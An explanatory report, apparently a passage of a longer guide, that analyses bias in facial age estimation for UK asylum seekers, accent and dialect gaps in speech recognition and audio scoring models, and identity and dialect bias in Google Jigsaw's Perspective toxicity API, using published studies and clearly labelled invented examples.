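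The software classed more than a third of 16-year-olds as adults on "application" photographs, which staff at US immigration offices take with proper lighting and a plain background. On "border" photographs, which immigration officers take with a webcam, often in poor light or with the person's head at an angle, it classed more than two thirds as adults. Hanaoka and colleagues found that other algorithms also did less well on border photographs. The two sets show the same kinds of people, so picture quality is probably the main reason.

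British photographs may resemble the worse set. The Home Office had pictures of about 500 people taken both at first encounter and months later, and officials described the quality of the earlier pictures as "routinely worse".

Across all of NIST's photographs, Cognitec's software classed more than half of the 16-year-olds born in West Africa as adults, but fewer than a quarter of those born in Eastern Europe. The difference between the sexes was less consistent, as the software did worse on boys in border photographs and on girls in application photographs.

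The two tests are easy to confuse. Jha, for instance, wrongly credits the two-thirds figure to the leaked report. The Home Office included asylum seekers in its test but did not identify the software. NIST named Cognitec's software but did not test it on asylum seekers, so the public has seen no results for that software on the people it is meant to assess. NIST's six regions of birth cover Sudan and Afghanistan but leave out Eritrea, another country whose refugees often arrive without documents, and all of the Middle East.

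Cognitec (2025) announced in August 2025 that its previous algorithm had the best average ranking in NIST's test across both sexes and all six regions. That ranking used the average error in years. Hanaoka and colleagues warn that this is the wrong measure for checking whether someone is over an age threshold, because it does not count how many people the software estimates to be much older than they are.

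The two-thirds figure also depends on a cut-off of exactly 18, which the Home Office has not said it will use. In the guide, officials write that the software could allow a margin similar to the one officers already apply, but they don't give a number.

### What a higher cut-off does

The usual remedy is to raise the cut-off, and an invented example shows how this affects two groups differently. Suppose a system estimates the ages of 16-year-olds in groups A and B. The estimates in each group form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.5 years, but they average 18.2 in group A and 16.2 in group B. The system also estimates the ages of some 20-year-olds, and those estimates average 21 with the same standard deviation.

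| Invented example | Cut-off 18 | Cut-off 21 | Cut-off 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, 16-year-olds classed as adults | 53.2% | 13.1% | 1.02% |
| Group B, 16-year-olds classed as adults | 23.6% | 2.7% | 0.09% |
| Gap, in percentage points | 29.6 | 10.4 | 0.93 |
| Ratio of A to B | 2.3 | 4.8 | 11 |
| 20-year-olds classed as children | 12% | 50% | 88% |

The gap shrinks from 30 points to less than one, while the ratio grows from about 2 to 11. This happens because a bell curve falls by a larger proportion with each step away from its centre. A cut-off of 24 is 2.3 standard deviations above group A's average but 3.1 above group B's, so almost nobody in group B exceeds it.

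Out of 1,000 children in each group, the higher cut-off prevents about 520 in group A and 235 in group B from being classed as adults. Group A benefits more, yet the ratio makes its treatment look worse than before. Choosing a cut-off by the ratio alone would mean returning to 18 and misclassifying hundreds more children in both groups. For a child at the border, the absolute risk surely matters more. The ratio is useful for showing which group bears the remaining errors. At a cut-off of 24, if the groups were the same size, about 11 in every 12 misclassified children would come from group A.

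Officials could equalise the two rates by using a cut-off of 26 for group A and 24 for group B. But then they would have to sort people by origin, which someone without documents may be unable to prove.

Lighthouse Reports found the same pattern in NIST's results for Cognitec. At a cut-off of 18, the software was more than twice as likely to class a West African 16-year-old as an adult as an Eastern European one. At 24 it was more than ten times as likely. Lighthouse Reports does not give the rates behind the second ratio, but NIST's figures for Cognitec's previous algorithm suggest that they are small. With a challenge age of 25 and application photographs, that algorithm passed these shares of 17-year-olds as adults:

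| Born in | Boys | Girls |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern Europe | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| East Asia | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| East Africa | 0.6% | 8% |

For boys born in West Africa, the share was 4%, plus or minus 2 percentage points. The Eastern European rate was zero, so a ratio between the two would be meaningless, but the 4-point difference is easy to understand. The main concern is the East African girls, and averaging their results with the boys' would hide about half of the problem.

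NIST's summary of regional differences has the same weakness as the ratio. It uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality on which 0 means that every region has the same error rate. For 17-year-old boys at a challenge age of 25, Cognitec's previous algorithm scored 0.53. An algorithm from a Chinese company, Hangzhuo AIlu, scored 0.15, which looks much fairer, but it had high error rates in every region, judging between 34% and 68% of the boys to be 25 or older.

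The higher cut-off also stops more adults, and how many depends on the setting. At a challenge age of 25, Cognitec's previous algorithm would have stopped about 14% of adults if customers of every age from 18 to 71 were equally common, which a shop can tolerate. Among 20-year-olds, however, it would have stopped 87.5%. Adults who claim to be 17 are rarely middle-aged, so the figure at the border would probably be closer to 87.5%. A high cut-off would therefore mostly identify as adults people who look well into their twenties, whom officers are already supposed to be able to recognise. A low cut-off would classify more people as adults, including far more children.

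### Whether officers do better without it

The best argument for the software is that officers make many mistakes on their own. POST gives official figures of 6,400 age-assessment cases in the year to March 2026. Officials initially judged the person to be an adult in 43% of them. Biometric Update's *UK migrant age assessment errors intensify debate over biometric age estimation* reports that officers judged 1,885 people to be adults in the second half of 2025, and that later assessments found 326 of them, or 17%, were children. Another 377 cases were still undecided. The true share of children is probably higher, since many of the 1,885 never had a full assessment.

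The independent inspector of borders examined a sample of decisions from 2023–24. Local authorities later decided the cases of 29 people in the sample whom the Home Office had treated as adults, and found that 22 were children. This is a small number of cases, and presumably the doubtful ones, but it gives little reason for confidence in officers' judgement.

The officers' 17% can't be compared directly with the software's two thirds, because the 17% is a share of the people judged to be adults, while the two thirds is a share of the 16-year-olds. If 100 children of 16 and 900 adults arrived, and a system classed 67 of the children and all of the adults as adults, only 67 of its 967 adult decisions would be wrong. That is 7%, well below the officers' 17%, even though the system would have misclassified two thirds of the children. A fair comparison would have officers and software judge the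 same faces, of people whose ages the testers know, and the Home Office has not published one.

Officers would not use the software on someone they are satisfied is a child, so the 16-year-olds it assessed would tend to be those who look old for their age. The software also relies on appearance, so it would probably overestimate the ages of many of them too. An officer might then take its estimate as independent confirmation. Anna Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch told Lighthouse Reports that people are prone to trust a computer over their own judgement, which researchers call automation bias. But an unexpectedly low estimate could make an officer reconsider, which would protect some children.

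The Home Office told Lighthouse Reports that the software is an "assistive tool" that does not overrule human judgement, and that officers will always treat people as children when their age is uncertain. That safeguard works only if the officer is still uncertain after seeing the estimate. An estimate of 23 for a child of 16 could well make the officer confident that the child is an adult.

### Hard journeys and newer algorithms

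Critics also object that hardship can make children look older than they are. In an open letter published by Human Rights Watch in June 2026, *UK: Home Office Should Halt AI Experiment on Children Seeking Asylum*, 63 organisations wrote that violence, malnutrition, lack of sleep and exposure to salt water make the faces of child asylum seekers age early. If so, software trained on other children would overestimate their ages, however accurate it was elsewhere.

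In the leaked report, officials noted what looked like an effect of this kind, but they couldn't test it systematically. Their photographs from first encounters were poor and showed people who had just finished the journey, so either the image quality or the journey could have caused the errors. Taking good photographs at arrival would help separate the two. Finding out the true ages would be harder, because the people whose ages officials dispute have no documents.

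The organisations go further, arguing that there is no lawful way to collect training photographs from child asylum seekers and no way to get accurate results without them. The second claim is less secure than the first, because nobody has measured how large the effect is or whether other training data could correct for it.

Cognitec told Lighthouse Reports that it was not allowed to comment on the Home Office project. On bias in general, it said that every algorithm in NIST's test shows such differences, that the causes are complex and often related to image quality, and that its own bias is low compared with algorithms of similar accuracy. NIST's figures for the previous version of Cognitec's algorithm support the claim of lower bias, at least for 17-year-old boys. Its Gini coefficient was 0.53, lower than those of the similarly accurate algorithms from Regula (0.66) and Idemia (0.58 and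 0.75). But image quality probably does not fully explain the bias, because differences between regions also appear on the better application photographs. Cognitec says it is diversifying its training and test data and changing how it trains its models.

The industry appears to be improving. In April 2025, *FATE* (Hanaoka, 2025) reported average errors on good photographs ranging from 1.8 years for Eastern European men to 3.3 years for East African women. In February 2026, an algorithm from ROC brought the average error for West African men down to 2.5 years (Biometric Update, *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut*). By May, the differences between groups were falling among the newest entries, and Cognitec had reduced its error for East African women (Biometric Update, *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*).

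However, this improved Cognitec algorithm is the one that classed more than half of West African 16-year-olds as adults. A smaller average error helps, but with a cut-off of 18, overestimating by two years is enough to class a 16-year-old as an adult. The Home Office has commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, to review its trials independently. To be of much use, the review would need to give error rates by age, sex and region of birth, at the cut-off officers will use and on photographs taken at the border.

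## Speech services that mishear some speakers and mark others down

An automatic speech recognition (ASR) service turns a recording into text. Customers use it to caption videos, take dictation and run voice assistants, and some feed the text into other software. Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025) describes employers who score transcribed interview answers, schools that use voice AI for reading tests, and tools that listen to doctors' appointments.

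The provider has to assume how people will pronounce their words, and the service mishears speakers when those assumptions are wrong. Newer audio models process the sound directly, so they could recognize every word correctly and still give the speaker a lower mark.

### Counting the wrong words

The standard measure of transcription is the *word error rate*. A tester compares the software's transcript with a careful human one and counts the words that the software replaced (substitutions, S), left out (deletions, D) and added (insertions, I). The total is then divided by the number of words in the human transcript (N):

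Word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose someone says "She caught the next bus and told me about it", and the software transcribes it as "She cot the neck bus and then told me about". The software has replaced two words, added "then" and left out "it". That is four errors in ten spoken words, or a word error rate of 40%.

The word error rate can exceed 100% if the software invents enough words. It also counts every error equally, regardless of how much it matters. *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance* (Li, Cohen and Pakhomov, 2024) gives the example of a speaker who stumbles and says "on the on the rise". Software that transcribes this as "on the rise" is counted as making two errors in five words, though the reader loses nothing. Leaving "not" out of a medical note counts as only one error, though it can reverse the note's meaning.

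### The 2020 test of five services

In 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues published a test of the speech services sold by Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. They used 19.8 hours of interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers from five US cities and matched the audio by age and gender. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers.

The researchers also counted how often a transcript was practically useless, with at least half the words wrong. Stanford Engineering's *Automated speech recognition systems often misinterpret black speakers* reports that they cut the recordings into samples averaging 15 seconds, and that this happened in more than 20% of the Black speakers' samples and fewer than 2% of the white speakers'. Errors were most common for Black men, and the gap was wider for people who used more African American English, a variety of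 English with its own consistent rules of grammar and pronunciation.

Two parts of a speech recogniser could have caused this. The *acoustic model* matches sounds to possible words, and the *language model* estimates how likely each sequence of words is. African American English has a habitual "be", as in "he be working", which means that he usually works. A language model trained on few examples of this construction may bias the transcript towards different words.

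The companies kept their language models secret, so Koenecke and colleagues examined three public ones. *Hey ASR System! Why Aren't You More Inclusive?* (2022) recounts that these models assigned higher probability to standard grammar, but on average predicted the Black speakers' words better than the white speakers'. The researchers then compared identical phrases spoken by Black and white speakers, and the gap in error rates was just as large. Grammar and vocabulary could not explain a gap on identical words, so the researchers concluded that the acoustic model was at fault.

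### Whether old tapes explain the gap

Comparing identical phrases controls for wording but not for recording equipment. The white speakers' interviews came from California. The Black speakers' interviews came from a separate collection, the Corpus of Regional African American Language, which several groups of researchers had recorded in different places with different equipment, partly on magnetic tape.

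Li and colleagues tested how much recording quality affected Whisper, a speech recogniser from OpenAI. Whisper's word error rate was 56% on taped interviews from Princeville, a town in North Carolina, and between 25% and 27% on digital recordings from two places in Georgia. The researchers then found a documentary in which Black residents of Princeville give similar interviews to a professional film crew. On 316 utterances from the film, the error rate was 29%.

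So better sound may remove almost half the errors and bring Princeville's error rate close to Georgia's. The evidence is not conclusive, because nobody recorded the same conversation on both kinds of equipment. People may speak more formally to a film crew, and an editor may cut the mumbled parts. Princeville's speech also seems unusual in itself. Li and colleagues trained small language models on the other places' transcripts, and for most of the models, Princeville's transcripts were the hardest to predict.

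The objection seriously weakens the 16-point gap as a measure of the effect of dialect alone. It also offers a second explanation for why, in the 2020 results, the services transcribed Black speakers from Rochester, New York, about as well as white Californians. Koenecke and colleagues had attributed this to the Rochester speakers using fewer features of the dialect, but the Rochester interviews were also recorded digitally. However, Li and colleagues did not test any white speakers, so they could not show how much of the racial gap would remain if everyone had the same microphone.

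### Four groups from one region

*A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to answering that. It tested four commercial services, as they stood in 2022, on recordings of 16 people from Washington State, four from each of four ethnic groups. All the recordings were made under the same conditions, and the speakers read listed words inside a fixed sentence, "write ___ today", so differences in recording conditions or grammar could not affect the results.

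| Word error rate | Amazon | Apple | Google | IBM | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 7% | 14% | 16% | 21% | 15% |
| African American | 9% | 24% | 26% | 21% | 20% |
| Yakama (Native American) | 12% | 24% | 23% | 23% | 21% |
| Mexican American | 13% | 24% | 21% | 35% | 23% |

A gap between Black and white speakers therefore remains when the recording conditions are the same. It is 5 points here instead of 16, but the two figures aren't comparable, because reading single words is a much easier test than conversation and reveals fewer dialect differences. Scott and colleagues write that the gap was consistent across services, but their table shows gaps of 10 points for Apple and Google, 2 for Amazon and zero for IBM. Each group had only four people, so one unusual speaker could move its average considerably.

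The study's main contribution is to connect errors with particular sounds. Many Americans pronounce "cot" and "caught" alike, but when speakers who distinguish them said "caught", the services often wrote "cot". Some speakers pronounce "pin" and "pen" alike, and some drop the last consonant of a word, so that "test" became "tess" and "next" became "neck". The two vowel patterns generally coincided with more errors for African American speakers than for white speakers, while dropped consonants caused more errors for Yakama speakers. The researchers checked a sample of 200 errors by listening to the recordings and inspecting images of the sound. About 85% of the errors they had attributed to pronunciation showed the expected feature.

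Scott and colleagues conclude that pronunciation is the main source of the gap, which is plausible because everyone read the same words. But the three pronunciation patterns in the published counts explain very little of it. With Apple's service, they coincided with 13 of the 1,854 errors on African American speakers and 10 of the 1,218 errors on white speakers, so they account for 3 of the 636 extra errors on African American speakers. A provider that collected more recordings of "caught" and "pen" would probably fix those words but leave most of the gap.

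### Newer systems and more accents

Services have improved a great deal since 2022. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether the gap closes by itself as models grow, using 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025. They used eight sets of recordings, mostly of people who speak English as a second language. In each set, they compared a standard American or southern British accent with the accent that had the highest average error rate.

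The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points, between Irish and southern British English, to 26 points, between Vietnamese-accented and standard American readings of *The Little Prince*. The gap shrank reliably over time in only two of the eight sets. In one of these, the British and Irish set, it widened again with the latest releases, back to its average for the whole period.

Metzger and colleagues think the cause is what developers choose to test. Of the 61 evaluations on English speech in the developers' technical reports, 12 took any account of accent. Mainstream American English was always included. Developers will notice before release if a new model does worse on American speech, but they may not notice if it does worse on Ugandan speech. In the most extreme case, a 2023 model that Meta designed to cover more than 1,000 languages had an error rate 65 points higher than an earlier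 version of Whisper for speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language.

These are worst cases because the researchers picked the worst-served accent in each set. They also compared different organisations' models, so the results don't show that any one provider's service deteriorated. But a customer that switches providers does risk such a deterioration.

### What mishearing does to people

A few wrong words in a transcript can cause a customer's downstream system to misjudge the speaker. Ezema, Chandler and colleagues (2025) studied software that rates the quality of tutors' teaching from what they say. Black tutors were rated higher than white tutors when the software used human transcripts, but this advantage disappeared with automatic transcripts, which had more errors for Black tutors. A manager who saw only the ratings would have had no reason to suspect that transcription errors had affected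 them.

*Decoding disparities* (Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues, 2024) compared transcripts of Black and white patients talking to nurses at home. According to *Beyond Time Saved*, all four transcription systems tested, two of them Amazon's, did worse for the Black patients. The largest differences were in emotional and social language, which nurses use to judge how a patient is coping.

Transcription errors also influence human judges. *Lost in Transcription* (2026) found that errors in automatic subtitles lowered people's ratings of both the speaker and the content.

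Users put considerable effort into avoiding such errors. Liang and Wassink (2026), in *This Wasn't Made for Me*, surveyed 215 speakers of underrepresented dialects in Atlanta, the Gulf Coast, Miami Beach and Tucson. Most felt that voice technology did not account for their cultural background and needed constant adjustment. They exaggerated their pronunciation or switched to a more standard way of speaking. Many understood that the software was not designed for people like them, yet they often blamed themselves when it failed. Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, had earlier found that errors made African American users feel like outsiders.

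A word error rate does not measure any of this. If someone repeats a request three times in an unnatural voice, the provider's records may show a correct transcript at the end. Liang and Wassink had no comparison group of mainstream speakers, who also get annoyed with voice assistants, so it is hard to say how much of the frustration comes from dialect. They also recruited regular users of the technology, so they probably missed the people it had served worst, who had given up on it.

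### Audio models that give marks

Suppose an employer uses an audio model to score recorded interview answers. Two applicants give the same answer, word for word, one in a mainstream American accent and the other in a Vietnamese accent. The model transcribes both answers without errors but gives the applicant with the Vietnamese accent a lower mark for content.

Better transcription couldn't fix this. In the older arrangement, a speech recogniser transcribes the words and a separate program scores the text, so an accent can lower the score only by causing transcription errors. If there are none, two people who read the same script produce the same text, and the scoring program can't tell them apart.

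An audio model receives the recording itself, so its score can depend on the voice as well as the words. Improving its transcription only helps it get the words right. In the example, the words are already the same, so the lower mark must come from how they sounded or from chance. A customer that found such a model's transcripts accurate could wrongly conclude that it treated every accent alike.

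Scores for delivery are harder to judge. An employer hiring for a call centre may reasonably care whether callers will understand an applicant, but a model's rating of her accent is a poor measure of that, and using it as one would be measurement bias.

To mark content, the customer could go back to the two-step arrangement. He, Qi and colleagues, in *The Model Hears You*, point out that audio models retain details such as intonation that transcription would discard. They want deployers to consider the principle of least privilege, a computer security rule that a program gets only the access it needs. A model marking the content of an answer doesn't need the voice. However, a transcript brings back the older problem of misheard words, which hid the Black tutors' better teaching.

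### How much accent matters in tests

Tests from 2026 suggest that accent affects audio models, though the effect is often small and depends on the task. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) measured how helpful models' answers were when people with different accents asked for help. Accent made no significant difference overall across 2,880 scores on a five-point scale, but a large share of the answers scored three, so the scale could hardly register a subtle effect. When the judge had to choose the better of two answers, those given to speakers with Eastern European accents won only 31.6% of the time and lost overall to those given to speakers with every other accent. The models were about equally polite to everyone, with 88% of the respectfulness comparisons ending in a tie.

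*VIBE* (2026) measures how much a model's answers shift across five tasks when the speaker's accent changes. On recordings of 24 speakers, the shift was largest when the speaker wanted advice (8.25 on the study's scale) and smallest when the model was reviewing job candidates (1.97). This is mildly reassuring for job applicants, because reviewing candidates is the task closest to giving marks. One model, DeSTA, showed the most accent bias in four of the five tasks, and the models ranked similarly on a second set of recordings. If the bias is a fairly stable feature of each model, a customer can reduce it by choosing a different one.

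Many such tests use synthetic voices, which might mislead a model in ways that real voices would not. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) checked for this with voices cloned from real speakers and found closely matching patterns. It also found that changing speech speed affected the models more than changing volume. People often speak more slowly in a second language, so some apparent accent bias in natural recordings could be a reaction to speed.

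Even a small average effect can matter when a customer uses the scores to pick a few people. In an invented example, 1,000 applicants from each of two groups receive interview scores on a five-point scale. Each group's scores form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and the average is 3.5 in one group and 3.3 in the other. If the employer invites everyone who scores at least 4, it will invite about 159 people from the first group and 81 from the second, so a 0.2-point difference in averages gives the second group about half the first group's chance of an invitation.

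### The interview at Intuit

In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado and its partners filed a complaint against Intuit, which makes the tax software TurboTax, and HireVue, which sells a platform for automated video interviews. More than 60% of the hundred largest US companies use HireVue's algorithms, according to Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*.

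The complaint concerns D.K., a deaf Indigenous woman who had worked for Intuit for several seasons and applied for a promotion. It alleges that Intuit made her take an automated video interview through HireVue and refused her request for a human captioner. Intuit then rejected her, and the feedback advised her to practise "active listening". The complaint also alleges that the speech recognition in such interviews works worse for deaf and non-white speakers, and that both companies broke state and federal discrimination law.

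Both companies denied the allegations. Intuit said it provides reasonable accommodations to all applicants. HireVue's chief executive said the complaint was mistaken about the technology, because Intuit had not used a HireVue AI assessment in this interview. If that is correct, no algorithm marked D.K. down. The complaint about captions would remain, because an applicant who can't follow the questions is at a disadvantage whether a person or software scores the answers. As in Manjang's case against Uber, outsiders can't tell whether the software or the people using it caused the harm.

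The complaint was filed with the Colorado Civil Rights Division and the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Filing it starts an investigation but does not establish that either company did anything wrong. Federal law bars the commission from publishing the charges it receives, so a case like this can end in a dismissal or a private settlement without an announcement.

The research supports the complaint only indirectly. Scott and colleagues found more errors for Yakama speakers than for white speakers, but none of the error rates above are for deaf speakers.

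### What the remedies have achieved

The results of Metzger and colleagues show that training on more speech of every kind has not reliably closed the gap. Choosing the speech deliberately works better. *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023) describes a program that searches a large pool of recordings for those likely to contain African American English. The developers used the selected recordings to train an existing recogniser further. Its errors on African American English fell by 7.7%, and the gap with mainstream American English fell by 38.9%.

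Both figures are relative, and the second makes the improvement look larger than it is. Suppose the error rates had been 20% and 16%. Cutting the 20% by 7.7% gives about 18.5%, or about one and a half fewer wrong words per hundred for the speaker. If the other rate stays at 16%, the gap shrinks from 4 points to about 2.5, a fall of nearly 39%.

Tuning a model on one community's recordings can produce larger gains that don't carry over. Li and colleagues tuned Whisper on parts of the African American collection and reduced its average error rate on the rest from 34% to 27%. But when they tried a tuned model on the Princeville documentary, its error rate was 82%, compared with 29% for the original Whisper. The tuned model had presumably adapted to something in its training interviews other than the dialect. They had also tuned only the part of Whisper that writes the words, not the part that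 processes sound, which may be the wrong choice if pronunciation is the main difficulty. Tuning on Black speech worked better in Ezema and colleagues' study of the tutors, where it reduced both the transcription gap and its effect on the ratings but did not remove either.

Reporting results by accent lets customers choose a better model, though it doesn't itself improve any model. In the Washington State recordings, a customer that moved from Google's service to Amazon's would have cut the error rate for African American speakers from 26% to 9%, and the gap with white speakers from 10 percentage points to 2. Neither tuning experiment on African American English achieved nearly as large an improvement. It is less clear whether publicity also makes speech providers improve, as it did with gender labels. Koenecke and colleagues named five companies in 2020, but nobody has repeated their test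 on the same recordings, as Raji and Buolamwini did with their test of gender labels.

*Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* (Cunningham, Adjagbodjou and colleagues, 2025) reviews 44 papers on the subject, 31 of them from machine learning and language processing. It identifies a critical gap in work on giving affected communities a say in how providers build and govern these systems. Most participants in Liang and Wassink's survey were willing to help improve the models.

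The remaining remedy is to let people avoid the speech service by typing their answers or speaking to a human interviewer. None of these studies measured how applicants fare when they do. It is the only one of the four remedies that entirely removes mishearing for the person who uses it, and the customer can offer it without the provider's help. However, it doesn't improve the service for everyone else, and it works only if applicants know they can ask and employers agree. Typed answers may also go to a language model whose output is affected by written dialect.

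## Perspective API: one toxicity score for every community

Software can misjudge written language as well as speech. Perspective API is a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit that rates how toxic a piece of text is. A website sends it a comment, gets back a score between 0 and 1, and decides how to use that score. For example, the website might hide every comment that scores above 0.7 or send those comments to a human moderator.

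Perspective API launched in 2017, covers 18 languages and at its peak handled 500 million requests a day, including some from the New York Times and Vox Media. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study the service. It closes on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind and offers customers no direct help in moving to another.

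### What the score leaves out

Perspective scores only the words of a message, regardless of who wrote it, to whom, or what came before. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) gives the example of "don't tell your mum about our chats". This message may be part of grooming if an unknown adult sends it to a 13-year-old, but it is harmless if the child's older sister sends it while planning a surprise present. A service that scores only the words has to give both messages the same score.

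Jigsaw's published definition of a toxic comment requires it to be both rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave the discussion. But according to Hartmann and colleagues, the raters who labelled the training comments were told that either condition was enough. A rude remark that would drive nobody away could therefore count as toxic, and customers got scores based on a broader definition than the published one.

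The link between toxicity and leaving is doubtful. When Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues (2025), whom Hartmann and colleagues cite, removed toxic posts from people's social media feeds, those people spent less time on the sites.

A Perspective score is also easy to misread as the chance that a comment is toxic, because a score calibrated on the provider's collection may be badly calibrated for a customer's site. Jigsaw adjusted its scores on a collection in which half the comments were toxic. Suppose that 70% of the comments scoring 0.7 in that collection were toxic, a ratio of 7 toxic to 3 harmless. On a site where only one comment in ten is toxic, harmless comments are nine times as common as toxic ones, so the ratio becomes 7 to 27. The chance that a comment with this score is toxic falls to about 21%.

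### Why "I am a gay man" scored as toxic

*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, by Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw (2017), reports that early toxicity classifiers gave unreasonably high scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". The classifiers were trained on 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles, and people had marked each comment as toxic or not.

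The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. In a test sample from the same source, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training data had the same rate, about 640 training comments contained "gay" and about 370 of those, or 58%, were toxic. The last column of this table repeats the calculation for other words. The results are approximate because the published frequencies are rounded and some of the words are rare.

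| Word | Share of toxic comments containing it | Share of all comments containing it | Comments with the word that were toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | about 58% |
| queer | 0.3% | 0.06% | about 48% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | about 38% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | about 19% |
| white | 0.9% | 0.7% | about 12% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | about 6% |

"Gay" is the only word in "I am a gay man" that helps predict toxicity, since the others appear in all sorts of comments. In the training data, "gay" usually appeared alongside abuse. Even if the raters had marked every insult correctly, the data would still have contained too few neutral sentences about gay people, which is an example of representation bias.

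To measure the problem, Dixon and colleagues filled sentence templates with many different identity words. "I am a ___ person, ask me anything" is harmless whichever word fills the gap, and "I hate all ___" is toxic. They generated 77,000 test sentences this way, half of them toxic. An unbiased classifier would make mistakes equally often for every word in this counterfactual test.

They then added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used the affected words, assuming that encyclopaedia text is harmless. People checked 1,000 examples and agreed in 99.5% of cases. They also matched the passages to the comments in length, because toxic comments tend to be short and the classifier was sensitive to length. As a control, they trained another classifier with 4,620 randomly chosen passages.

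The neutral examples reduced the differences in false positive rates between identity words by 29%, while the random passages increased them by 5%. Performance on ordinary comments barely changed. The fix took little effort, but it left most of the differences in place and helped only with words that someone had listed.

Templates are also much simpler than real conversation. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2021 test by Röttger and colleagues that included harmless uses of reclaimed slurs, such as "We fought hard for queer rights." Four systems, two of them commercial, classified only about 18% to 40% of these correctly.

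The effect of a wrong score depends on how the customer uses it. Dixon and colleagues imagine a classifier that scores every comment containing "gay" too highly. On a site that deletes high-scoring comments, this error makes it harder to discuss gay people. On a site where moderators read the highest-scoring comments first and publish each one after reading it, the error gets those comments published sooner, which is unfair to the other commenters. If the moderators publish all the comments together at the end, the error may not affect the commenters.

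### Dialect and the people who label it

Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%. In African American English the two sentences mean the same thing, and speakers of the dialect do not consider the second one toxic. The example comes from *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019).

These two sentences cannot show how widespread the problem is. In two collections of tweets that researchers use to study abuse, Perspective's scores rose with the likelihood that a tweet was in African American English (correlations of 0.31 and 0.45). In a random sample of tweets, the correlation was only 0.06. The two collections probably exaggerate the pattern, since one of them began with a search for terms from a hate speech database.

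Sap and colleagues also trained their own classifiers on the two collections. One classifier wrongly labeled 46% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in English more typical of white Americans. Yet its overall accuracy was higher on African American English, at 94% against 88%. Most tweets in its collection were labeled "offensive", especially those in African American English, so a classifier that overused the label would usually be scored as correct. A customer that compared only accuracy would have concluded that the classifier worked better on African American English, even though it wrongly flagged a larger share of the inoffensive tweets in that dialect.

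The classifiers had learned from raters' labels, so Sap and colleagues tested whether more information about a tweet would change raters' judgments of it. They collected ratings of 1,351 tweets from three separate groups of online workers. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw its likely dialect, and the third also saw its author's likely race.

| Raters who answered "yes" about tweets in African American English | Tweet only | Likely dialect shown | Likely race shown |
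|---|---|---|---|
| Is it offensive to you? | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |
| Could it be offensive to anyone? | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |

The extra information made raters less likely to think a tweet could offend anyone, but the fall from 26.9% to 23.2% in the other row could be due to chance. The instructions for the two informed groups explained that certain words are usually harmless in African American English, so the raters may have been following that advice more than responding to the dialect. Some may also have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. Still, all three groups rated the same tweets, so a good part of the "offensiveness" that classifiers learn from such labels must depend on what raters know.

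This is measurement bias. A stranger's opinion of an isolated tweet is a poor stand-in for how the people in the conversation would take it, and it is worse when the stranger doesn't know the dialect. (Dialect can also affect how language models judge people, such as job applicants.)

### Why more data solves only part of the problem

More data helps with identity words because the right examples were missing, as with Suresh and Guttag's smile detector. The dialect problem is closer to their hiring model, because many of the labels are wrong and the same kind of raters would mislabel new tweets too.

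*Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared correcting the labels with several automatic ways of reducing bias. The original classifier wrongly flagged 16.8% of harmless tweets in African American English. The best automatic method, training only on the third of tweets that were hardest to classify, reduced this to 13.7%.

To correct the labels, the researchers used GPT-3, a language model, to rewrite tweets from African American English into English more typical of white Americans. If a tweet was labeled toxic but a classifier rated the rewritten version harmless, they changed the label. This changed the labels of 954 of 8,260 tweets and reduced the false positive rate to 12.7%.

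They also tested the classifiers on tweets whose authors had stated their race. The original classifier flagged 12.6% of tweets by Black authors and 7.2% of those by white authors, a gap of 5.4 percentage points. The gap was 5.3 points after training on the hardest tweets, 4.3 with the most successful automatic method on this test, and 3.7 after correcting the labels, about a third smaller than the original. These tweets had no toxicity labels, so the researchers had to assume that Black and white authors were equally likely to write something toxic. They also warn against using GPT-3 in this way in practice, because its training data probably included little African American English.

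One alternative is to hire raters from the communities concerned. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), Goyal, Rosen and colleagues at Google and Jigsaw asked African American raters, LGBTQ raters and raters who were neither to judge the same 25,500 comments from news sites. Five people from each group rated every comment on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic".

On average, LGBTQ raters were slightly more likely than the comparison group to call a comment toxic, and African American raters did not clearly differ from it. But for about one comment in eight, the African American raters' average rating differed from the comparison group's by at least a full point, in either direction, and the same was true of the LGBTQ raters. Some of this is probably chance, because an average of five ratings is noisy. However, 71% of these comments mentioned an identity, compared with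 about half of the comments on which the groups' averages matched exactly.

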